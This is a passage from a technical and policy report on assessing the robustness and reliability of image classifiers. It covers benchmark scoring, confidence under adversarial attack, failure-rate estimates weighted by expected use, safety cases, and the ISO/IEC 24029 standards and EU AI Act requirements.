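Here sᵢ is the network's result for property i, wᵢ is the weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation across networks. Standardizing the results this way solves the problem of scale, but makes each network's score depend on how good the other networks are. If the average network keeps 15% of its accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a network that keeps 25% gets a high score of +2 for that property even though it misclassifies most attacked pictures.

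With the default weights, adversarial robustness makes up one eighteenth of the QUBA score, a third of the share given to the network's number of parameters. The top-ranked network, EVA02-B/14, keeps 21% of its accuracy under attack. This ranking may be sensible for developers who don't expect attackers, and others can change the weights.

### One rule for every kind of input

Spratling applies the same rule to all inputs, to avoid mixing different measures. The classifier rejects an input if its confidence is below a threshold, which the assessor sets so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean pictures it classifies correctly. A decision counts as right if the classifier accepts an input and names the correct class, or rejects an input it would have got wrong. Rejecting a picture it would have classified correctly is an error, as is accepting anything from an unknown class.

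The benchmark covers clean, corrupted and attacked images, images of new classes, and unrecognisable images such as random pixels or coloured blobs. The table gives the share of correct decisions for some CIFAR-10 networks. The two WideResNets are large networks from the RobustBench leaderboards.

| Network and training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | New classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
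| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-18, PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| WideResNet, adversarial (L∞), with MeanSparse | 92.1% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 69.5% |
| WideResNet, adversarial (L2) | 93.5% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 77.4% |

The adversarially trained networks are poor at rejecting meaningless images. On CIFAR-100, the top network on the RobustBench list for L∞ attacks made the wrong decision on about 94% of them. Spratling argues that much of the effort spent on adversarial robustness may have been wasted, since an attacker can fool these networks with random images that are easy to generate. That overstates the problem, because an attacker who wants a malicious program to pass as harmless gains nothing from submitting noise.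 Adversarial training does not always produce this weakness. ConvNeXt-L, an adversarially trained ImageNet network, handled 99.0% of unrecognisable images correctly, though only 46.7% of pictures of new classes.

These figures are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, since rejecting a picture can count as a right decision. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 48.8% of pictures correctly under L∞ attacks and 59.4% under L2 attacks, but made the right decision on 68.6% of attacked pictures. Whether a rejection is a success depends on what happens next, since it can leave a patient without a result, as happened in Thai clinics.

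The average still depends on how the assessor divides up the inputs. Spratling averages over types of input so that adding another dataset of unknown classes does not change the balance, but two of the five types are unknown inputs, which therefore make up 40% of the score. If new classes and unrecognisable images counted as one type, the MeanSparse network would average 76.6% and the PixMix network 69.4%, reversing their order. The ranking also depends on the threshold. When Spratling set it to accept 99% of correctly classified clean pictures, the PixMix network stayed first, but the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from third to last among the five training methods tested, almost level with the adversarially trained version.

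Spratling's fixed threshold exposes a weakness in AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a classifier in use has to apply one threshold to every input. The ordinary ResNet-18 has an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 on the three datasets of new classes, which looks very good, but with the fixed threshold it made the right decision on only 74.6% of those pictures.

### Whether stated confidence stays useful

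Many of these safeguards depend on confidence falling when the classifier is wrong. Corso and colleagues found that calibration often gets worse under distribution shift. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and horse give "dog" a confidence of 63% instead of 84%. Temperature scaling improved calibration on most of the networks. If it raises the calibration score from 0.6 to 0.9, the overall score rises by 0.06, even though the classifier's answers don't change.

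Better calibration also doesn't necessarily make correct answers easier to tell from wrong ones. Kalita and Singh measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling.

They also tested 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and under 19 simulated corruptions. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on the clean images and 0.835 across the corruptions, so it remained useful for ranking answers. But under the noise corruptions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, and a confidence threshold chosen on clean images would therefore let many errors through.

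Confidence is misleading under attack. Kalita and Singh tested whether confidence could separate clean pictures from pictures altered with PGD, and found an AUROC of 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. At the larger budget, a random attacked picture therefore had higher confidence than a random clean one about 98% of the time, and rejecting low-confidence inputs would remove mostly clean pictures. An attacker could use this against Spratling's rejection rule, so the shares for attacked pictures in that benchmark are best read as upper bounds.

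Checking whether the answer stays the same under mild changes, such as slight blur or rotation, worked much better against these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Kalita and Singh then let the attacker search for errors that would also persist under the mild changes. When the search gave heavy weight to persistence, detection at a budget of 4/255 failed completely (AUROC 0.09), but only 6% of the attacks still changed the answer. With a lighter weight, 70% succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67, so an attacker can evade the check to some extent and still cause many errors. They tested only four networks against this attacker, and a stronger search might do better.

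An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar picture, meaning one from outside the training distribution. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks are much less robust to such attacks. Neither Corso and colleagues nor Spratling tested them, so a classifier could do well on both their attack tests and their tests of unfamiliar inputs and still fail when an attacker alters an unfamiliar picture.

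## Reliability estimates weighted by expected use

An average of several scores can help a developer choose between classifiers, but it is not a failure rate. For decades, engineers have estimated the failure rates of ordinary software by testing it on the inputs that users are likely to give it.

### Testing on a sample of real use

The simplest method is to draw n inputs at random from the operational profile, run the classifier on them and have people check the answers. If the failure probability per input is λ and the inputs are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

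(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, or λ ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An assessor who sees no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that λ is below about 3/n, the same limit as for random alterations of a single picture. To show that a classifier fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 labelled inputs without an error. If one of them fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

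A collection of difficult cases does not provide a reliability estimate weighted by expected use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

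An assessor can test rare conditions more often than they occur in use, as long as the estimate corrects for it. If fog makes up 5% of use but 50% of the tests, each failure in fog should count as a tenth of a failure.

The 3/n rule also requires independent inputs. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so 30,000 of them may contain little more information than a few hundred separate scenes. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied the effect of an assessor's doubt about independence, using the example of a classifier that decides when to overrule an autonomous car's driving software. They calculated the lowest confidence in a failure probability below 1% that was compatible with the assessor's prior evidence.

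If the assessor is certain of independence, this confidence keeps rising as the run without failures gets longer. If the assessor has any doubt, it rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes could also come from a long easy stretch, such as months of good weather. This is a worst case over everything the assessor has not ruled out, so the assessor's actual confidence need not fall. The calculations apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings, so the count of failure-free operation restarts when the classifier is retrained, unless a further argument justifies carrying over the old evidence.

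### Dividing the inputs into cells

Labelling 30,000 inputs is expensive. Zhao and colleagues try to learn more from each label by also testing the classifier on nearby inputs, whose correct class they can infer. They demonstrate the method on a toy problem from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes.

They first measure the smallest distance between collected points of different classes, which is 0.004013 on a square with sides of length 1. They then divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. If the classes really are that far apart, all the points in a cell have the same correct class.

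They then estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every collected point and adds the bumps, so cells near many points get a high probability. This step requires no labels.

They then draw random points in each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong. They take the correct class from a labelled point in the cell. If a cell contains labelled points of both classes, they assume the classifier always fails there. If a cell has no labelled points, they use the classifier's own most common answer there as the correct class.

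Finally, they add up the results:

λ = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate in that cell.

Suppose that a road-sign classifier has only three cells, for clear days, nights and fog. Their probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the failure rates are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.4. The failure probability per input is

0.70 · 0.001 + 0.25 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.0257.

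Fog accounts for one input in 20 but for more than three quarters of the failures. If a foggy season changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the weighted failure rate more than triples, to 0.0846, although the classifier is the same. A plain average of the three failure rates would be 14% in both seasons. The aggregate robustness score in *TestifAI* (2026) is also a plain average, taken over combinations of alterations such as rotation, so it does not estimate how often a classifier will fail in use.

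Both the probabilities and the failure rates are estimates, so the sum has a standard error:

√( Σ [ λᵢ² · Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · Var(λᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) · Var(λᵢ) ] ).

Adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimate gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. With 1,000 random tests in each of the three cells and cell probabilities known exactly, the bound in the first case is about 0.029. If the 5% share of fog has a standard error of two percentage points, the bound rises to about 0.042. Better weather records would lower this bound, but more tests of the classifier would barely change it.

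The formula fails for cells where the tests found no errors. If 100 draws produce no failures, the estimated failure rate and its variance are both zero, even though the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3%. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, warn that approximate methods can miss critical adversarial examples and overstate robustness. They use an exact binomial test, the kind of calculation behind the 3/n rule.

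### Results on toy data and pictures

The table gives the published results for three toy problems and two image datasets, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The last column weights all tested cells equally.

| Data | Test error | Estimated failure probability | Plain average over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.30% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.80% |
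| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | 10.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% | 23.81% |

If a test set mirrors expected use, its error rate is already an unbiased estimate of λ, so the first two columns of figures should roughly agree. But on the sparse points, the new estimate is almost ten times lower. The rule for empty cells seems a more likely cause than the one Zhao and colleagues give, which is that classifiers of such simple points are very robust. If the classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the rule treats its answer as the correct class and counts the cell as free of errors. This would also explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty.

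Pictures have too many pixel values for a grid. Dividing the range of each of the 784 values in an MNIST picture into ten intervals would create 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They used eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed space but measured failure rates on full-size pictures. To do this, they used multilevel splitting to test random alterations around many samples from each cell.

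Even then there were too many cells to test them all, so they tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

Testing only the most probable cells can miss the worst ones. In the road-sign example, leaving out fog and rescaling the other two probabilities gives a failure probability of 0.6% instead of 2.57%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach of testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of expected use and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest, which adds one percentage point to the estimate. They give no upper bounds for the picture results because their method for estimating failure rates did not provide a variance.

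The estimates for pictures are probably higher than the test errors because of the random alterations. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) used an extended version of the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, altering CIFAR-10 colour values by up to 0.1 of their range, about three times the usual L∞ budget. Real photographs already contain camera noise, and Zhao later warned against double-counting variation that the sample already includes. The 23.4% is therefore better read as a failure rate under strong added noise than as a forecast for ordinary photographs.

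### The six assumptions

Three of the method's six assumptions concern the correct class. Zhao and colleagues assume that different classes are separated by a minimum distance that can be estimated from the data, that every cell smaller than this distance has a single correct class, and that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

Because new data may contain closer pairs, Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring the distance again during use and redrawing the cells if it changes much. The vote in empty cells can also choose a wrong answer even when the classifier beats random guessing. With ten classes, a classifier that is right 20% of the time beats guessing, but if it gives the same wrong answer the other 80% of the time, that answer wins the vote. The method then records a failure rate of 20% instead of 80%.

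The fourth assumption, that the collected data mirror expected use, is often false. An assessor can instead estimate the profile from unlabelled inputs recorded during operation. If there are too few records, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles rather than a single one. If fog could make up 5% to 20% of the road-sign inputs, the assessor would report a failure probability of roughly 2.6% to 8.5%.

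Zhao and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Real changes in light or shadow follow their own patterns, so this assumption needs evidence for each application.

The last assumption, that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent, has the clearest effect on the stated uncertainty. The cell probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot be fully independent. In the Siemens problem, neighbouring cells also share nearly the same error, because each bump has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells. These errors do not cancel in the sum as independent errors would.

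The published upper bound for that problem is 0.4899%, implausibly close to the estimate of 0.4891%. It is also inconsistent with the variance listed beside it, 0.000004, which would give a bound of about 0.9% under the method's own formula. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard error. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify but consider the model useful as a first approximation, which seems fair for the estimate but not for the bound.

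### Operational adversarial examples

The operational profile can also guide the search for errors. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines operational adversarial examples as those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. For example, fixing a road-sign classifier's error on a slightly overexposed stop sign, which may appear every day, improves reliability more than fixing its error on a strange pattern of pixels that may never appear on a road.

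One proposed method repeats five steps. The developer estimates the operational profile, then chooses starting inputs that are both common and likely to lie near errors. The developer next uses the gradient to search around each input for errors, favouring alterations that look natural. The last two steps are to retrain the classifier on the errors found and estimate its reliability again. The loop continues until the failure probability is low enough.

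This was a research plan without experimental results. Its final step also needs a new sample of inputs from expected use, because a classifier that has just been trained on inputs it misclassified may do much better on those than on others like them.

### From a classifier to a whole system

A misclassified image may cause a collision or have no effect, depending on the rest of the system. Dong and colleagues therefore use the estimate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment.

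Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They trace the data flows between components and ask what would happen if, for example, a value were wrong or late. A wrong class from the object detector could make the vehicle go too close to a pipe. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to the accident. If either of two rare failures is enough to cause it, their probabilities roughly add up, but if both are needed and they are independent, the probabilities multiply.

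An assessor can work backwards through the tree from a tolerable accident rate to a target error rate for the classifier. Suppose a collision requires both a misclassification and the failure of a backup sensor, and the backup fails once in 1,000 times. To keep the collision rate below one in 100,000, the classifier's error rate must be below one in 100. If the same murky water causes both failures, the target has to be much stricter.

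Dong and colleagues wanted to base the tolerable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found that performance statistics were lacking. Their argument also covers only classification, not whether the vehicle locates and tracks objects correctly and in time.

The extended method picks regions around collected pictures at random and weights each region's failure rate by its estimated probability, whereas the earlier version tested only the most probable cells. Random selection gives rare inputs a chance of being tested, but it adds a seventh assumption, that the random choice of regions causes nearly all of the uncertainty.

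The weighting also seems to count frequency twice, because common inputs already appear more often among the collected pictures. For example, if common inputs make up 90% of the pictures and fail 1% of the time, and rare ones make up 10% and fail 20% of the time, the correct overall failure rate is 2.9%. Also giving each common region nine times the weight of a rare one lowers the estimate to 1.2%.

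Dong and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary and adversarial training. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability but also reduced average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.92 to 0.85. For a real wheeled robot that recognised five road signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large may make the classifier less reliable overall.

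### Choosing which inputs to label

An operator may have thousands of unlabelled pictures from a new site but only enough money to label 200. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. The tests included digits, film reviews, Android programs and a steering task, under five kinds of shift: simulated corruption, adversarial examples, data from later years, data from another source and changed class frequencies.

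For classification, choosing inputs at random gave the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points. The best method for finding errors was DSA, which picks inputs whose internal values in the network lie unusually close to those of another class. It found about 105 errors on average, compared with about 16 for random choice, but its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 73 points. On unaltered MNIST digits, a network with 98.7% accuracy would seem to be about 48% accurate. The ranking of the methods changed little across kinds of shift.

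DeepEST, a method for estimating accuracy, was off by 22.7 points. That result may be unfair, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs. DeepEST deliberately selects inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, and its estimate is meant to correct for this.

Choosing test pictures at random is therefore the sensible default for an operator who wants to know a classifier's accuracy at a new site. It cannot support a claim about rare failures, since 200 correct answers in a row show only that the failure probability is below about 1.5%. If all the available pictures come from clear days, no method of choosing among them can reveal errors in fog.

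### Attackers do not sample from the profile

The main objection to these estimates is that an attacker chooses inputs because they cause errors, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues leave malicious attacks out of their work on operational adversarial examples because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe as a probability distribution. Zhao maintains that a reliability claim does not replace a separate argument about security.

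Weighting reliability estimates by expected use is reasonable for a wildlife camera, which few people try to fool. For a spam filter, attacks are part of ordinary use, so a sample of last month's messages already includes them. But spammers adapt, and this sample shows only how well the filter handles last month's attacks.

Another reply is to add attack scenarios to the estimate. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs and succeed with probability s, the total failure probability is

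(1 − q) · λ + q · s.

With the road-sign classifier's original λ of 0.0257, a 1% share of attacks (q) and a 90% attack success rate (s), the total is about 0.034. An attack search can give a minimum value for s. A value for q is harder to justify, because the share may rise as soon as attackers learn that an attack works.

It therefore seems better to report λ and s separately, with the threat model for each attack. An assessor who needs a single limit can calculate the largest share of inputs that could be attacks while the system still meets its reliability requirement. For example, if the total must stay below 5%, the road-sign classifier meets that requirement only while attackers supply less than about 2.8% of its inputs.

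## What standards and laws ask an assessor to show

International standards and European law set out which failures developers should examine and what they should document, but leave nearly all the numerical limits to the developer or to a regulator who reviews the particular product. If an assessor finds that a road-sign classifier fails on 2.57% of expected inputs and that an attack on it succeeds 90% of the time, the developer or regulator usually has to decide whether those rates are acceptable.

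### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, which publish voluntary international standards, cover the robustness of neural networks in the 24029 series. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, under the same title (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in 2026. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records that voting on it closed on 28 April, and ISO lists it as under development.

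Part 1 describes a six-step assessment in which the assessor states the robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, carries them out, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the classifier has met the goals. Goals have to be specific, so Part 1 rejects "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague. A network may meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on the inputs. A usable goal for a road-sign classifier might be to misread fewer than 2% of signs when visibility is 100 metres.

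If the classifier fails, the assessor goes back to an earlier step, and the permitted changes include new metrics as well as new tests. A developer could therefore loosen the criteria until the classifier passes. The draft of Part 3 makes this harder by requiring developers to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing.

Part 1 sorts the methods into three families. The last column gives examples from the evidence in earlier sections.

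| Family | Question | Evidence it accepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does a measured property reach its target? | Reproducible measurements on a stated dataset | Accuracy in simulated fog, robust accuracy under PGD |
| Formal | Does the property hold everywhere in a stated domain? | A proof | Certificates from α,β-CROWN |
| Empirical | Does the system behave satisfactorily in the scenarios tested? | Experiments, observation and expert judgement | Eye screening in Thai clinics, stickers on road signs |

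The empirical family consists of field trials, after-the-fact testing and benchmarking. Part 1 separates it from the statistical family because it can include subjective judgement, so another assessor may not be able to reproduce the result. The boundaries between families are not sharp. An ImageNet-C score comes from a benchmark, but anyone with the same network and images can reproduce it. Randomised smoothing falls between the statistical and formal families because its certificate is a proof that relies on a random sample.

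Under Part 2, a formal assessment starts with an exact model of the network and a precise requirement, for example that changing any one pixel of a picture leaves the label "car" unchanged. The assessor has to choose the requirement, including the size of the permitted change. The assessment ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results were common for some networks in the verification competition, and an assessor cannot count them as proofs.

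### What the draft on statistical methods requires

Under Part 3's rules for test data, an assessor may use pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test, such as two scans of the same tissue slide. The assessor may instead compare two separate datasets, one for normal and one for abnormal conditions, but the condition under test must then be the main difference between them. The Camelyon17 slides would not meet this rule as evidence about scanners, because the hospitals differ in more than their scanners.

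The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, whereas a car may encounter rain, darkness and a dirty lens together. After deployment, the operator must regularly collect new data representative of the classifier's use and check the classifier against the original thresholds.

The draft's rules for passing are weaker. One of its main measures is the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions, and a classifier counts as robust if the drop is below the threshold. Used alone, this measure can favour the worse classifier, as can the ratio of the two accuracies. If the limit were 15 points, Spratling's adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network would pass under simulated corruption and the ordinary network would fail, even though it was more accurate in both conditions. A limit on the drop therefore needs to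 be combined with a minimum accuracy.

Another measure is the share of tests that the classifier fails, which the draft compares directly with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the true failure rate is 6%. With 100 tests, the classifier has about a 28% chance of passing by failing fewer than five tests. With 10,000 tests, the chance is negligible. An assessor can guard against a lucky pass by requiring the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below the threshold. Part 1 calls for an appropriate statistical test, but the draft's pass rule for this measure doesn't include one.

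For adversarial examples, the draft recommends measuring the misclassification rate within a fixed maximum perturbation, and suggests PGD or the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It does not specify the size of that maximum or the number of attack steps, and it does not require attacks tailored to the defence. A network with hidden gradients could therefore pass. The draft also treats low entropy, where a classifier puts nearly all its confidence in one class, as a sign of robustness. This is poor advice where there are attackers, since the attacked pictures in Kalita and Singh's tests were often classified with higher confidence than clean ones.

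### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these standards, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its robustness requirements cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, so they would not normally apply to a wildlife camera or an ordinary spam filter. *Article 15* of the Act deals with accidental and deliberate causes of failure in separate paragraphs.

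Paragraph 4 covers accidents, requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. A flipped bit in memory is clearly a fault within the system. It is less clear whether fog counts, because the paragraph does not mention distribution shift and fog is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency. Paragraph 4 still seems to cover such changes, since paragraph 1 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, during which its surroundings will change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) likewise interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance.

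The paragraph allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A system that reliably detects fog and hands control to a person might therefore comply even if its classifier does badly in fog. The assessor would then have to test the detection and the handover, both of which NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.

"As resilient as possible" is difficult to apply literally, because increasing one kind of resilience can reduce another, as with the A1 training recipe, or reduce accuracy. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no rule for balancing accuracy against resilience.

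Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their outputs, with protection appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. This description does not require the alteration to be small, so it covers an advertisement redrawn from scratch as well as invisible noise. It fits the evasions that Gilmer and colleagues describe better than an L∞ budget does.

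Developers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to declare the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that they tested. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 sets a minimum, but Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The list of attacks in paragraph 5 resembles the taxonomy that NIST published in 2025. For classifiers and other predictive systems, NIST distinguishes evasion (altering inputs during use), poisoning (corrupting training) and attacks on privacy. It describes attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes a useful checklist for writing a threat model. But the taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, not problems such as fog or ageing cameras, and it defines terms without setting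 a test for classifiers to pass.

### Application dates and European standards

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

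A company that sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An unchanged classifier can still become less accurate as cameras, streets and users change, so this exemption leaves part of the problem of distribution shift unregulated.

The delay was partly because the supporting standards were late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects on which the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write specifications. Companies that follow a finished standard of this kind can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets a standard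 skip the final vote if the earlier public enquiry goes well.

Work on the robustness standard has partly started over. An earlier draft covered accuracy and robustness together, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) gives 6 January 2026 as the end of its comment period. The two subjects now have separate projects. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, while DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5 and gives its starting date as 4 August 2026. That is less than 16 months before the first obligations begin. Until the standards are ready, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers developers a non-binding guide, the *Robustness guideline*.

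Standards work on cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), draft prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, on what the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria. StandICT.eu says it is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with several others, so it has no room for a table of budgets and pass marks for each application. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed this standard and one on evaluating computer vision as under development, although the same committee had published a standard on quality management.

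### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars or aircraft. Both are in Section B of Annex I, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* keeps only a few articles of the Act in force for that section. Lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 applies to many of them, but the Commission may limit its application where device law already gives equal protection.

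The table compares the main documents in three sectors. The road-vehicle documents are ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI. The aviation documents are the rules that EASA, the EU's regulator, proposed in November 2025 and ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE. The medical-device documents are guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices.

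| Sector | Who defines the operating conditions | Attacks | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | The manufacturer | Mainly in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 | The manufacturer sets and justifies them |
| Aviation | The company seeking approval | Part of the information-security assessment | Fixed for failures of aircraft systems, not for a classifier's errors |
| Medical devices (US) | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Model evasion named as a threat | Set for each device |

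ISO 21448 fits distribution shift well because it covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as glare blinding a working camera. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They redesign the system to handle the known hazards and test further for unknown ones. The manufacturer also needs a target for the remaining risk. For a target of one dangerous misreading per million kilometres, it would need about three million kilometres of representative driving without a dangerous misreading, by the 3/n rule.

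Aviation sets the strictest numerical limits. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore divide the limit among components and rely on backups, so a classifier's permitted error rate depends on the rest of the design.

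The FDA's draft recommends test data that represent the intended patients, clinics and equipment, along with a plan for monitoring performance after release. Under separate guidance, manufacturers can agree future changes with the FDA in advance, including the tests that a retrained model must pass. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018. Before the main trial, they set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The trial measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and the system gave a result for 96.1% of patients. These figures apply to the clinics and the camera in the trial and do not measure performance on deliberately altered images.

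### Whether standards should set pass marks

All these documents name failure modes, and several require developers to justify their thresholds. But none specifies a combination of perturbation budget, fixed set of shifts and minimum score that would let an assessor pass or fail a classifier.

This is reasonable because an error in a cancer test does far more harm than one in a camera trap, and a budget in colour steps doesn't apply to the beam monitors at CERN, where engineers could measure the noise instead. A fixed list of shifts would also encourage developers to train for that list, which may help little with other shifts, as Patch Gaussian's results showed.

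A pass mark for accuracy under attack would be unstable too, because a better attack can lower a network's score. If the mark for CIFAR-100 had been 44%, the network with MeanSparse would have passed under AutoAttack and then failed under the tailored attack.

Developers who set their own thresholds have an interest in choosing ones that their product can meet. The draft of Part 3 allows a developer who set no threshold at the outset to base one on the classifier's measured baseline performance. The threshold may then reflect what the classifier already does instead of what its users need. Two companies could also both report that their classifiers are robust even though they tested them against different attacks and weather conditions.

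*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that suitable tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and that the planned European standards are still too general to offer developers a range of technical options. It proposes several layers of standards that leave more room for context. This seems better than a universal pass mark or complete freedom. A general standard could require every developer to state the budget and the reason for it, use attacks tailored to the defence, take the list of shifts from records of actual use, and report confidence bounds. Sector standards could then set the limits, or require someone other than the developer to approve them before testing begins.
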